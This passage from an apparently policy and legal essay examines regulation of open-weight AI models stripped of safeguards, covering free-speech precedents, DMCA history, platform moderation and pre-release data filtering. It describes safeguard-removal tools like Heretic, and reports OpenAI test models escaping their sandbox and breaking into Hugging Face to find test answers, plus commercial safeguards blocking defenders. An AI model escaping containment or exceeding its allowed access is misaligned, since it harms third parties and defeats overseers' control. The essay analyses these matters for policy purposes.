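These bills also differ in how much they would leave to the states. In June, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had circulated a draft that would freeze state AI laws for three years. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. If the freeze became law, a state might not be allowed to ban tools that strip safeguards.

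### The dispute over open weights

A broader argument began in July 2026, when the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign developers that were "stealing" from American companies. He meant distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some claimed that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Masnick, a critic of restrictions, doubts this because Fable 5 had not been available for long enough (*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, 2026).

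Nvidia, which makes AI chips, organised an open letter against restrictions, and most of the industry supported it. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined within days. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. It said it opposed a ban on open weights, but Masnick argued that the restrictions it favoured would have much the same effect.

The letter's economic argument was that when anyone can build on a model, more companies compete in models, chips and services, and prices fall. Customers can also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Masnick added that many of the best open-weight models are already Chinese, so if America restricts its own, developers elsewhere will build on China's. Weidmann objects on political grounds, telling NPR that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful alone "will lock in power structures forever".

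Safeguard removal is the best argument for restricting open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can strip out its safeguards, sometimes within hours. Henderson and Lemley accept that nobody can yet reliably prevent harmful changes to open weights, and the leading open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. If a future model could give serious help with a biological attack, takedowns and prosecutions after its release could not be relied on to reach every copy, so a government's best chance to act would be before release. This argument supports restricting models that tests show to be dangerous, but not restricting every open-weight model or singling out Chinese ones.

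The administration's stated reason was also different. Sanctions for distillation would punish a developer for how it trained its model, whether or not the model was dangerous, and would not affect versions of Llama or Gemma with their safeguards removed.

Both sides' predictions depend on whether an American restriction would change what people can get. It would change little for small models, which people can download from abroad, but it could matter more for models as large as Kimi K3, which most users cannot run themselves. A ban on offering such models commercially would bind American cloud companies and start-ups like Abliteration, and their customers would have to find a foreign service and trust it with their requests and payments.

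## Free speech, research and legitimate uses

An American law against programs like Heretic would have to satisfy the First Amendment's limits on restricting speech. Federal appeal courts have held since the late 1990s that computer code can be speech, but one of them still upheld the ban on DeCSS. By the same reasoning, a ban on removal programs would have a fair chance of being upheld, but a ban on research papers would almost certainly fail. Even a lawful ban can hinder legitimate work. The DMCA led some security researchers to delay or withhold their findings, and people who test AI models or defend computer networks sometimes need a model that doesn't refuse.

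### How the ban on DeCSS survived

Eric Corley, the publisher of *2600*, argued on appeal that the DMCA could not stop him from posting DeCSS because a program is speech. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley*, Judge Jon Newman (2001) accepted the premise that a program is speech. He reasoned that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would still be a novel, that a recipe is speech even though the cook needs an oven, and that programmers learn from each other's code.

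The harder question was how much protection DeCSS should get. When a government restricts speech because of its content, it needs a compelling reason and must use the least restrictive means. The test is easier to meet if the law has some other aim and limits speech only incidentally. That aim must be substantial and unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

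Newman applied the easier test because the DMCA restricted DeCSS only for what the program made a computer do. A recipe or blueprint has no effect until somebody understands it and acts on it, but a person who knows nothing about encryption can run DeCSS with a click. He compared the restriction to a ban on skeleton keys for jail cells, which would be just as valid if some of the keys had slogans on them. Congress could have left the code online and punished only the people who unlocked films, but the easier test did not require it to choose the least restrictive option.

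The order against Corley also covered links. Kaplan, the trial judge, had worried that website owners would stop linking if a link alone could make them liable. He therefore required clear and convincing evidence that the person responsible for a link knew the program was on the linked site, knew it was illegal to offer, and kept the link to spread it. The appeals court upheld the order without deciding whether the Constitution demands so strict a test. A similar rule for AI would affect anyone who publishes lists of models with their safeguards removed or recommends such models in a program's instructions.

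### Bernstein, Junger and the export of encryption

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software and counted posting it on the internet as export. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in source code (the form of a program that people write and read) and later in plain-English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish any of them, but eventually dropped its claim over the paper.

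In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code can also control a computer, but Fletcher rejected the idea that "one drop" of function could remove the protection that expression would otherwise have. The panel found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, they could take indefinitely long to decide, and no court could review the decision.

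Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive. The ruling also lost its force as precedent when the Ninth Circuit withdrew it for a rehearing that never happened.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Boyce Martin held for the Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code. Courts still consider what a program does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, but the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule will directly reduce it. The government had just changed the export rules, so Martin sent the case back without deciding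 whether they met that standard.

These rulings conflict with Newman's less than they appear to. Bernstein had to get an official's permission before he could publish, which American courts treat as the most suspect kind of restriction. Corley faced a statute with fixed terms and an order a judge issued after a hearing. A law requiring AI researchers to get a licence before publishing anything about refusals would resemble the export rules, while a ban on supplying programs made mainly to remove refusals would be more like the DMCA.

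### Recent rulings that favour regulation

Two later appeal decisions give a legislature more freedom to regulate. In August 2024 the federal appeal court in Washington, D.C. held that section 1201 regulates conduct, not speech, according to Mondaq's *DC Circuit rejects First Amendment challenge to the DMCA*. The Association of American Publishers, which supported the law, summarised the comparison with trespass by saying that a rule against entering property isn't a rule about expression.

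The other decision concerned a New Jersey law that made it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state digital instructions for making a firearm on a 3D printer. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such instructions, argued that all code is speech. In February 2026, the Third Circuit ruled in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for the court, observed that an act can teach something without being speech, and gave bank robbery as an example.

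Krause told courts to look at the technical form of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code conveys. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint included too little detail on these points, so the court never decided whether a gun file can be expressive. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is covered "without more". New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the justices requested an answer, and the state filed one on 25 November (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). By early December the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case.

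### From a paper to a file of weights

Of the things a ban might cover, a research paper probably has the strongest legal protection. The 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues traced refusal largely to one feature of a model's internal activity, but it has no effect on a model until someone understands it and writes a program. A law against publishing the paper would restrict its ideas directly, so the government would have to pass the hardest free-speech test. The government would probably fail, because developers need the same knowledge to build sturdier safeguards. The protection may not extend to a program released with the paper. Corley had attached DeCSS to an article about the program's origins, and the court barred him from posting the code but allowed the article.

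A step-by-step guide in ordinary English also has strong protection. Fletcher thought that Bernstein's written instructions were, if anything, closer to the core of the First Amendment than his source code. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, planned a textbook on security research with examples of code that could bypass protections. According to FindLaw's text of a 2022 appeal ruling, the trial judge thought the book unlikely to violate section 1201 because Green would design and market it for education. The government then conceded the point, and the appeal judges found that Green no longer faced a credible threat of prosecution, according to Stanford Fair Use's *Matthew Green v. DOJ*. A guide made up almost entirely of commands to paste into a computer would have less protection, because the reader can follow it without understanding it.

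A program like Heretic, which removes safeguards with one command, resembles DeCSS. Programmers can learn from Heretic's source code, so a court might well give it some protection. But most people who download it want stripped models, just as the dissenting judge in Bernstein's case thought most people wanted encryption and had no interest in discussing the code. Heretic also works as supplied, whereas Snuffle was a demonstration that could not encrypt anything until someone added a missing part. Under Newman's approach, a carefully drafted ban on such programs could survive. If judges followed Martin and asked for proof of harm, the government would have to rely on very few confirmed crimes.

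A file of altered weights seems the least expressive of all, since nobody can learn what its maker thinks by reading billions of numbers. Under Krause's test it might get no protection. But some alterations are plainly political. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. A law that banned removing any of a model's refusals would also forbid R1 1776, and Perplexity could reasonably argue that the law was suppressing a point of view.

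With the DMCA, Congress wanted to stop unauthorised access to films, an aim unrelated to anything DeCSS might communicate. But a legislature that banned removal programs would be worried largely about what stripped models tell people. A challenger could therefore argue that the law targets content, and that a model's account of how to make a poison is a recipe in Newman's sense, harmless until a person acts on it. The government would have a better answer for models that themselves attack computers than for models that only explain things. No American appeal court appears to have ruled on this argument.

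### What the DMCA cost researchers

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to try to defeat four hidden markings it planned to put in music files. Felten, the Princeton critic of DRM, led a team that reported defeating all four. The researchers gave up their claim to the prize money so that they could publish. In April 2001, shortly before they were due to present their paper at a Pittsburgh conference, a recording industry lawyer warned them that they could face action under the DMCA, and they withdrew the paper.

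With EFF's help, Felten's team sued for a ruling that publication was lawful. The industry said it had never intended to sue, and the researchers presented the paper that August, after the threat had delayed it by about four months. A judge dismissed their case in November because there was no longer a dispute to settle, and no court ever ruled on whether the threat was justified.

In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, the day after he gave a talk at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, about weaknesses in the protections on electronic books. His employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed the restrictions from Adobe's electronic books, which was lawful in Russia. Prosecutors charged him over the program, not the talk, but this did little to reassure other researchers. Adobe withdrew its support for the prosecution within a week, but Sklyarov spent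 about three weeks in custody. Prosecutors later agreed to drop his case in return for his testimony, and in December 2002 a jury acquitted ElcomSoft. Jurors doubted that the company had broken the law wilfully, which prosecutors had to prove.

Other researchers became cautious about disclosing flaws. In August 2001 Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, announced that he had found a serious flaw in a system for protecting digital video but would not publish the details for fear of liability under the DMCA. In 2005 J. Alex Halderman, a Princeton graduate student, found that copy protection on Sony BMG's music discs created security holes in customers' computers. He spent several weeks consulting lawyers before he told anyone, while customers remained exposed.

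The law already contained exceptions for research, but they were narrow. One applies only if researchers first ask the copyright owner for permission, and another covers only testing that the computer's owner has authorised. In 2006, after the Sony BMG affair, the Librarian of Congress exempted research on flawed disc protection. A broader exemption for good-faith security research came only in 2015, more than a decade after the original rules. Most of it took effect a year late, and the Librarian widened it in 2018.

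Supporters of the DMCA can reply that hardly any researchers were taken to court. The industry backed down over Felten's paper, and the government conceded that Green could publish his book. In 2017 the Copyright Office studied section 1201 and concluded that its overall structure was sound, as the court recounted in *Green v. United States Dep't of Justice* (vLex). EFF, which represented Green, answered that for 25 years people had needed to petition the Copyright Office before making lawful uses of locked works.

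The small number of lawsuits is good evidence that companies rarely wanted to punish academics, but poor evidence about the research that nobody attempted, because a scientist who drops a project after reading a lawyer's letter leaves no court record. Ferguson and Halderman show that this happened, but nobody has a reliable count. The burden also fell unevenly. Green's textbook was safe, but his fellow plaintiff Andrew Huang wanted to publish working code for a video device and discuss improvements with other engineers, according to Reason's extract from the 2022 ruling. Huang got no such concession, and the judges refused to protect him while the case went on.

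### Who needs a model without refusals

Safety testing is the clearest example of a legitimate reason to remove safeguards. Testers learn little about how much a model could help an attacker if the model refuses to try. OpenAI (2026) says it estimates its models' greatest hacking ability with their refusals reduced and without the filters that normally block dangerous work. A developer can make such a version for itself. An outside group checking an open-weight model has to remove the safeguards itself or use a copy from someone who already has, and it may not want to depend on the developer's goodwill.

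Security companies write attack code to test whether their customers' systems can withstand it, and they analyse malicious programs to see what they do. Websites that moderate content need large numbers of threats, scam messages and racist posts to train filters that recognise them. Using a model that will write these is cheaper than collecting them from real victims, and it spares staff from reading some of the worst material. Others object to a particular refusal, as Perplexity did with Chinese censorship.

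Few of these people need every safeguard removed. A moderation team doesn't need instructions for making nerve gas, and Perplexity aimed to remove political censorship. The tools for stripping models usually remove every safeguard, so public repositories now provide more access than the legitimate uses justify. Nobody has measured how many users fall into these groups.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

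In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The security team wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the team first tried leading commercial models. The requests were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker".

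The team ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Work that would usually take days took hours, and neither the stolen credentials nor the attacker's data left the company. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that this choice attracted more attention than the attack.

The episode shows that safeguards on commercial services can obstruct defenders at a bad moment, and that a capable model on their own hardware can help when this happens. It does not prove that defenders need stripped models. Hugging Face named Z.ai's own release as the model it used and did not report using a stripped one. AISI's testers had also met little resistance from GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks, so the model may have had no safeguards worth removing. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

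Hugging Face did not name the providers or say whether the models refused the requests or separate filters blocked them. Some providers accept such mistakes deliberately. According to The Stack, Anthropic had said two weeks earlier that it set its filters to block some requests that were probably harmless.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the attacker had been its own models. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, both with reduced refusals, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software that connected the test environment to the outside, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* pointed out that the guardrail problem had appeared on both sides of the incident. Testing is one of the best reasons to want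 a model with reduced refusals, and here a leading developer lost control of its models during a test. Reduced refusals were only part of the cause, since better isolation would also have kept the models inside the test environment.

### Ways to protect legitimate work

An exemption would let named groups, such as universities and security companies, do what the law forbids everyone else to do. It would give them certainty, but somebody would have to decide who qualifies. Halderman was a graduate student and Sklyarov worked for a company that sold circumvention software, and a cautious official might have excluded both. The DMCA's three-yearly reviews are slow for a field in which new models appear every few weeks. The exemptions they produce don't cover the supply of tools, so each researcher has to build their own. Officials may also refuse an exemption they think unnecessary, as they did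 for AI testing in 2024. If a new law covered publication as well as use, an exemption that depended on an official's judgment could face the objection that defeated the encryption licences.

If the law required intent, courts would not have to decide who counts as a researcher. Federal law already takes this approach to explosives, making it a crime to teach bomb-making if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent crime or knows that the pupil plans one. A similar law for AI safeguards would not cover papers, textbooks or most testing, but it would also miss most producers, because someone who publicly posts a model with its safeguards removed usually has no particular crime in mind and never learns who downloaded it. ElcomSoft's acquittal shows that a jury may take a requirement of wilfulness seriously even when the defendant openly sold the product. Lawmakers could catch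 more suppliers by lowering the standard to recklessness, but honest researchers who know that some of their readers are criminals would then have reason to worry.

Vetted access needs no new law. A developer checks who a customer is and gives approved defenders a model that refuses less. OpenAI has such a scheme, called Trusted Access for Cyber, and says it added Hugging Face after the attack. That was too late to help with the first investigation, so defenders have to enrol before they know they will need it. They also have to send the developer sensitive data, and the developer can turn away a competitor or a critic without giving a reason. If a developer hands over the weights instead, it has to trust every approved customer to keep them secure. Vetting can keep out strangers with bad intentions, but it would not have excluded the OpenAI staff who ran the ExploitGym test, because they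 had both permission and a legitimate purpose.

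## What hosting platforms can and cannot stop

Hosting platforms can act against stripped models without a new law. The First Amendment restrains only governments, so Hugging Face could delete every stripped model it finds without having to justify this to a court, but it has chosen not to. Its rules ban models designed for attacks, and in October 2026 it removed one whose maker had advertised it for that purpose, but thousands of other stripped models remain. Deleting more would make stripped models harder to find, but few popular ones would disappear, because other accounts hold copies and people can upload deleted files again.

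### What a host can do

When users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face can make it less visible in its trending list and feeds, ask the owner to put conditions on access, ask the owner to make it private, or disable access to it, according to the company's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* from 2023. Hugging Face can also suspend or close the owner's account, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* by ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks companies' terms.

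Making a model less visible mainly affects people who are browsing. Hiding it from search results as well would stop more casual users, but not those who follow a link from a forum.

Access conditions require users to accept terms before they can download the files. Stokel-Walker reported that one version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed already has such conditions. Its maker says it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Conditions may deter people who do not want their account linked to such a model, but anyone who accepts them can republish the files elsewhere without conditions.

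Deleting a repository cuts off everyone who relied on that page, and closing the account also removes the owner's other models. Most producers would lose little from a ban, since they published only one stripped model and could return under another name. The largest redistributor would lose more, having built up a following and handled users' requests in roughly 3,000 public discussions.

A host could also limit the conversion of stripped models into smaller versions, which is largely automated. Hugging Face could cap the number of converted models an account uploads, or tell redistributors to skip models labelled as stripped. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a model that nobody has converted is hardly available to application developers in practice, so limiting conversion might achieve more than pursuing producers. But anyone can run conversion software on their own computer,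 so the limit would mostly stop people who lack the skill or patience to do that.

All these measures depend on finding the models first. Hugging Face's *Moderation* describes a procedure that begins with a user's report, which opens a public discussion. The company asks owners to make reasonable efforts to deal with reports. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) said the company preferred users and repository authors to settle conflicts themselves, "intervening only when necessary". This may work when an owner has described a model carelessly, but the owner of a model stripped of its refusals usually removed them on purpose.

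### Rules against attacks, not against stripping

Hugging Face forbids content designed to disrupt, damage or "gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code". ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces the clause. Neither phrase clearly covers a model just because someone has removed its safeguards. The model will probably write malicious code on request, but whoever modified it may not have intended an attack. Weidmann, Heretic's author, told Stokel-Walker that removing the safeguards only turns a model into "an answering machine".

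Hugging Face could remove stripped models in general without rewriting its policy, because a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content* lets it moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances. Another clause requires users to minimise the risk of their uploads being used to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Read literally, it would rule out most stripped text models, because removing every refusal increases both risks. But ConductAtlas labels it as a duty on Australian users, so it may not apply to most people who produce these models.

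GitHub, which hosts programs for removing models' safeguards, has a narrower ban. It forbids using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as by delivering malicious software to victims. It allows "dual-use" content, which can help both defenders and attackers, and assumes that people who post it mean well. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explains that the company made this permission explicit because people could read its earlier, broader wording as hostile to security research.

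If attackers abuse a dual-use project very widely, GitHub may restrict access to it. It usually does this by requiring visitors to log in, and removes the project only as a last resort. The restrictions are temporary where feasible, and GitHub says it does not use them to purge every copy. A program like Heretic removes safeguards from a model file on the user's own computer and attacks nobody, so it appears to comply with these rules whatever people later do with the model.

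Hugging Face has not applied its stricter rule consistently. Stokel-Walker reported that in July 2026 the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name described it as "for offensive cyber". The same producer's other models with their safeguards removed stayed up, as did models from other producers that advertised the same purpose. The makers of one claimed that in tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which record what a victim types. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

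Some of the remaining models break the rule as clearly as the one that Hugging Face removed, judging by their makers' own descriptions. But even consistent enforcement would have limited effect, because a producer can delete the word "offensive" from a model's name and upload the same weights again. A rule about purpose would still make it harder for criminals to identify the models best suited to attacks, without affecting novelists or people annoyed by pointless refusals.

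Under a ban on all stripped models, Hugging Face would not need to judge a producer's purpose, but it would have to decide whether the ban covered Perplexity's R1 1776, which removed Chinese political censorship, and base models that never had safety training. A rule based on what a model will answer would also remove widely used base models, while a rule based on whether someone had removed safeguards would leave equally compliant models up. Andrew Arditi, whose research on refusal led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn" about stripped models.

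Producers would also stop using the labels that now make stripped models easy to find. A host could then trace which models were built from which others and what data they were trained on, as Lin and colleagues did from outside the company. It could also test each suspected model with a set of harmful requests, but this would take computing power and produce some errors.

A clearer rule would not help much unless Hugging Face enforced it. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, although the company's policy already forbids non-consensual sexual content. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) reports that AI Forensics, the watchdog that tested nine image tools on the platform, also obtained sexualised images of children.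 It adds that regulators in Britain and the EU were examining the matter. Hardly anyone defends such images, so they are a much easier case for a host than a text model that answers any request.

Hugging Face, which has more than 18 million users, may also change owners, since Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026 (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). Nvidia can afford more moderators and has more to lose from a scandal. It promised that the site would stay open and that developers could keep using other companies' chips, but neither promise settles whether stripped models can stay.

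### The youtube-dl dispute

A legal notice can make a host act even when the host's own rules would not. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies, complained to GitHub about youtube-dl, a free program for downloading YouTube videos. According to Engadget's *GitHub revamps copyright takedown policy after restoring YouTube-dl*, the association argued that the program gave people the means to circumvent YouTube's protection, in breach of section 1201. It also claimed that the program's documentation invited people to pirate several popular songs.

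GitHub took down youtube-dl. ZDNet's *GitHub reinstates youtube-dl library after EFF intervention* reported that users kept re-uploading it and that GitHub warned them its automated systems might ban their accounts. The removal also affected people who had no interest in pirating music. WITNESS's *Archivists’ Victory over Overbroad Copyright Claim* describes the concern among human rights organisations, which rely on such tools to archive online material. On 12 November a GitHub spokesperson told Human Rights Watch that section 1201, as applied to source code, was "outdated and too broad", but that the company still had to comply.

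GitHub restored the program later that month, after EFF sent a letter defending it. EFF argued that section 1201 did not apply because YouTube, unlike subscription services, does not encrypt its video streams. GitHub said it had learned new facts about how the program worked and had listened to developers' objections.

The association had also used a takedown procedure meant for infringing material, such as copies of songs, against a program, youtube-dl. Under that procedure, section 512 of the DMCA protects a host from liability for its users' copyright infringement if the host promptly removes infringing material after a notice. According to EFF, GitHub accepted that an accusation under section 1201 does not make a valid takedown notice under section 512. GitHub promised to have technical experts review such accusations in future and to let owners dispute them before it removed any code.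 It also set aside $1 million to help developers fight unjustified claims.

The new policy did not make youtube-dl lawful. Yout, a service for saving audio, says it uses a version of youtube-dl, and it later lost its section 1201 case in a district court. GitHub's *Yout amicus* (2023) disputes that ruling because the videos are publicly accessible. If other courts follow the ruling, GitHub's reason for restoring youtube-dl will look weaker than it did in 2020.

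A section 1201 notice against Heretic would probably fail GitHub's review, because anyone can already read and copy an open-weight model's files. The record companies could at least point to a technical measure that restricted users' access to copyrighted songs.

A copyright notice against a stripped model fits section 512 better, because the file is largely a copy of the developer's own model. Its validity still depends on whether copyright protects the weights and what the licence allows. Uploaders can contest a notice at Hugging Face by sending a counter-notification, after which the claimant has 14 business days to take legal action. Many uploaders probably wouldn't contest it, because American law requires a counter-notification to include their name and address. If one did, the developer would have to drop the claim or ask a court to rule on a copyright it might not have.

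### How payment companies changed Civitai

Civitai, a site where people share AI models for making images, changed its rules in 2025 because its payment processors objected to its content. It first banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that the site also made content depicting real people harder to find and stopped users from making money from it.

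Despite these changes, Civitai customers could no longer use cards to start a membership or buy "Buzz", the site's currency for generating images, from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month, Civitai also banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the site gave new American and European laws as a further reason. In July, the rival site Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models after similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025).

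Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. But it gave uploaders a short grace period before the deletions, and users had already begun archiving the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that they had put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face by July. The users organised this in a chat channel with hundreds of members, some of whom shared software that transferred models in batches.

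So at least a tenth of the number deleted had moved to Hugging Face within about two months. Other copies may have gone elsewhere, and 404 Media found only those it could trace through the archive. The copies on Hugging Face were harder to find because the archivists gave them generic names such as "Test model", so searching the site for a celebrity's name would not turn them up. Users had to know about a separate website that matched the old names to the new pages. This would have stopped many people who had only browsed Civitai, but hardly anyone already in the chat channel.

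Hugging Face could have blocked some of these uploads automatically. Civitai identified each file by a fingerprint, a string of characters calculated from the file's contents, and the Zurich researchers had a list of fingerprints for the deleted models. An exact copy has the same fingerprint under any name, so a host with the list can recognise it. But any change to the file produces a new fingerprint, including the conversion that people routinely do when they redistribute language models.

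Payment companies had power over Civitai because it charged people to use models. Most language models with their safeguards removed are free, so their producers have no card payments to lose. Paid services such as Abliteration and Venice are more exposed to this pressure, as 321 Studios was when it sold DVD-copying software. Payment companies could also threaten Hugging Face, but they would be facing a much larger business, especially once Nvidia owns it.

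Pressure from payment companies works quickly, but they don't have to justify their rules to courts or voters. The bans Civitai adopted under this pressure also covered fetish images that involved no real person. A security company that needs a model without refusals might lose access in the same way, with less chance to appeal than under a law with exemptions.

### What deletion would remove

Counts from 10a Labs can be used to estimate how much a host could delete by acting against a few accounts. Its search of Hugging Face found 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 repackaged copies, for a total of 11,635 repositories. The 22 largest producers made 31% of the originals, or about 1,076. The three largest redistributors made 4,205 of the copies (2,905, 936 and 364).

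| What the host deletes | Repositories deleted | Share of 11,635 |
|---|---|---|
| All originals by the 22 largest producers | About 1,076 | 9% |
| All copies by the three largest redistributors | 4,205 | 36% |
| Both | About 5,281 | 45% |

Acting against three redistributors would remove about four times as many repositories as acting against 22 producers. This supports 10a Labs' conclusion that redistribution is the narrowest point in the supply. But the share of repositories removed does not measure how many models would become unavailable.

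A host can delete most of a model's repositories without making the model unavailable, as long as the original stays up. If the host deleted all 4,205 of the largest redistributor's copies, anyone could still download the 3,471 originals. The deletion would inconvenience users with ordinary computers, who might have to convert an original themselves or find one of the 3,959 copies from other redistributors.

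Deleting the producers' originals would make some models unavailable, but only those without copies. To remove the others from its platform, a host would also have to delete every copy, including those whose names and descriptions don't identify the source.

Deleted models can also return. In early 2026, people were uploading between 879 and 1,077 stripped models and copies a month. At that rate, they would replace 4,205 repositories in four to five months. Replacement would take longer if the three redistributors who had made about half of all the copies stayed away, but somebody else could take over their work. Producers were adding about 338 originals a month after Heretic's release, enough to replace 1,076 originals in just over three months.

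The account of one of the three redistributors has disappeared, but the study does not say whether Hugging Face or the owner closed it. 10a Labs also did not measure whether fewer people downloaded stripped models afterwards, which would have been better evidence than any count of repositories.

Counting repositories could also make deletion look less effective than it is. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most popular models of all kinds account for 49.6% of downloads, while about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads. If models stripped of safeguards follow a similar pattern, deleting a few hundred popular ones and their copies could affect more people than deleting thousands that hardly anyone uses. Hugging Face can identify the popular ones from its download records. Some users would switch to the next most popular model, but others might give up.

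A host would have to avoid deleting harmless models along with the stripped ones. One of the three largest redistributors has published more than 26,000 models, nearly all of them ordinary. Closing that account to remove 364 stripped copies would also remove thousands of models that people use, so Hugging Face would do better to delete the copies individually.

### Other registries and torrents

Hugging Face can delete models only from its own platform. One of the infected files it disabled in November was still available on Ollama, and Chinese sites make their own decisions about removal. Removing a model can still reduce its use if users have to move to a host that is less familiar or harder to search. The British blocks of pirate sites suggest that such measures work better when they cover many sites at once.

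Action by several hosts at once would matter for stripped models because many developers do not download them directly from Hugging Face. Only 14% of the applications that 10a Labs examined mention direct Hugging Face downloads in their instructions, while about three times as many mention Ollama. If Ollama stopped offering the Dolphin models by default, that might affect more new applications than Hugging Face deleting a thousand obscure models, although developers could choose another source.

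Some people use stripped models without downloading them, by messaging a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram. 10a Labs found 110 applications that mention a connection to Telegram. A model host cannot shut down a chatbot that already runs on a separate copy of the model, though Telegram could close the chatbot's account.

Torrents don't need a host to store the files. People who have a file send pieces of it directly to those who want it, and an index only helps them find one another. Closing the index makes the files harder to find but leaves them on users' computers. A file stays available only while somebody who has it keeps sharing it, so popular models would probably survive, but obscure ones could disappear.

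In 2026 some supporters of stripped models began preparing for removals, including by setting up torrent indexes. A December 2026 post on PyTorchKR, a Korean forum for AI developers, examined a members-only index. On 30 November the index listed 33 items totalling about 936 gigabytes, 23 of them stripped models. Hugging Face has thousands of stripped models by comparison, and the index's membership requirement would keep out most casual users.

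On 1 December, all 30 Hugging Face repositories those items came from were still online, with no conditions on access, so the index had not yet preserved anything that Hugging Face had deleted. If Hugging Face began removing repositories on a large scale, the index's members would already have copies to upload elsewhere, as Civitai's users did in 2025.

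## What developers can do before releasing a model

Courts and hosting platforms act after a model is public, but its developer can act earlier. How much a law can add depends largely on how hard the developer makes it to remove the model's safeguards. A ban adds little when anyone with Heretic can remove them in ten minutes, because so many people can do it.

A ban on removing a model's safeguards is more likely to work if few people are able to remove them. Suppose a ban deters nine in ten of those people, and each decides independently. If 10,000 people are able to do it, about 1,000 will go ahead, and one would have been enough, since everyone else can copy the result. If 50 people can do it, there is a 0.5% chance that nobody will go ahead. If only five can, the chance is 59%. These figures are illustrative, and a ban would deter fewer people in countries that don't enforce it. But Denuvo's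 protection mostly held while apparently only two people were working on cracking it. Safeguards that take expertise and money to remove also leave the police fewer suspects, who have more to lose.

Developers have three main ways to make misuse harder before they publish the weights. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model so that its safeguards are harder to alter, or delay the release.

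### Leaving dangerous material out

Removing a model's refusals reveals much less if the model never learned the answers. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on text without material related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

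The researchers first searched for documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. More than 90% of the documents did not, so they needed no further checks. A small AI classifier could then check the rest, and the whole process took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the dangerous subjects and did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

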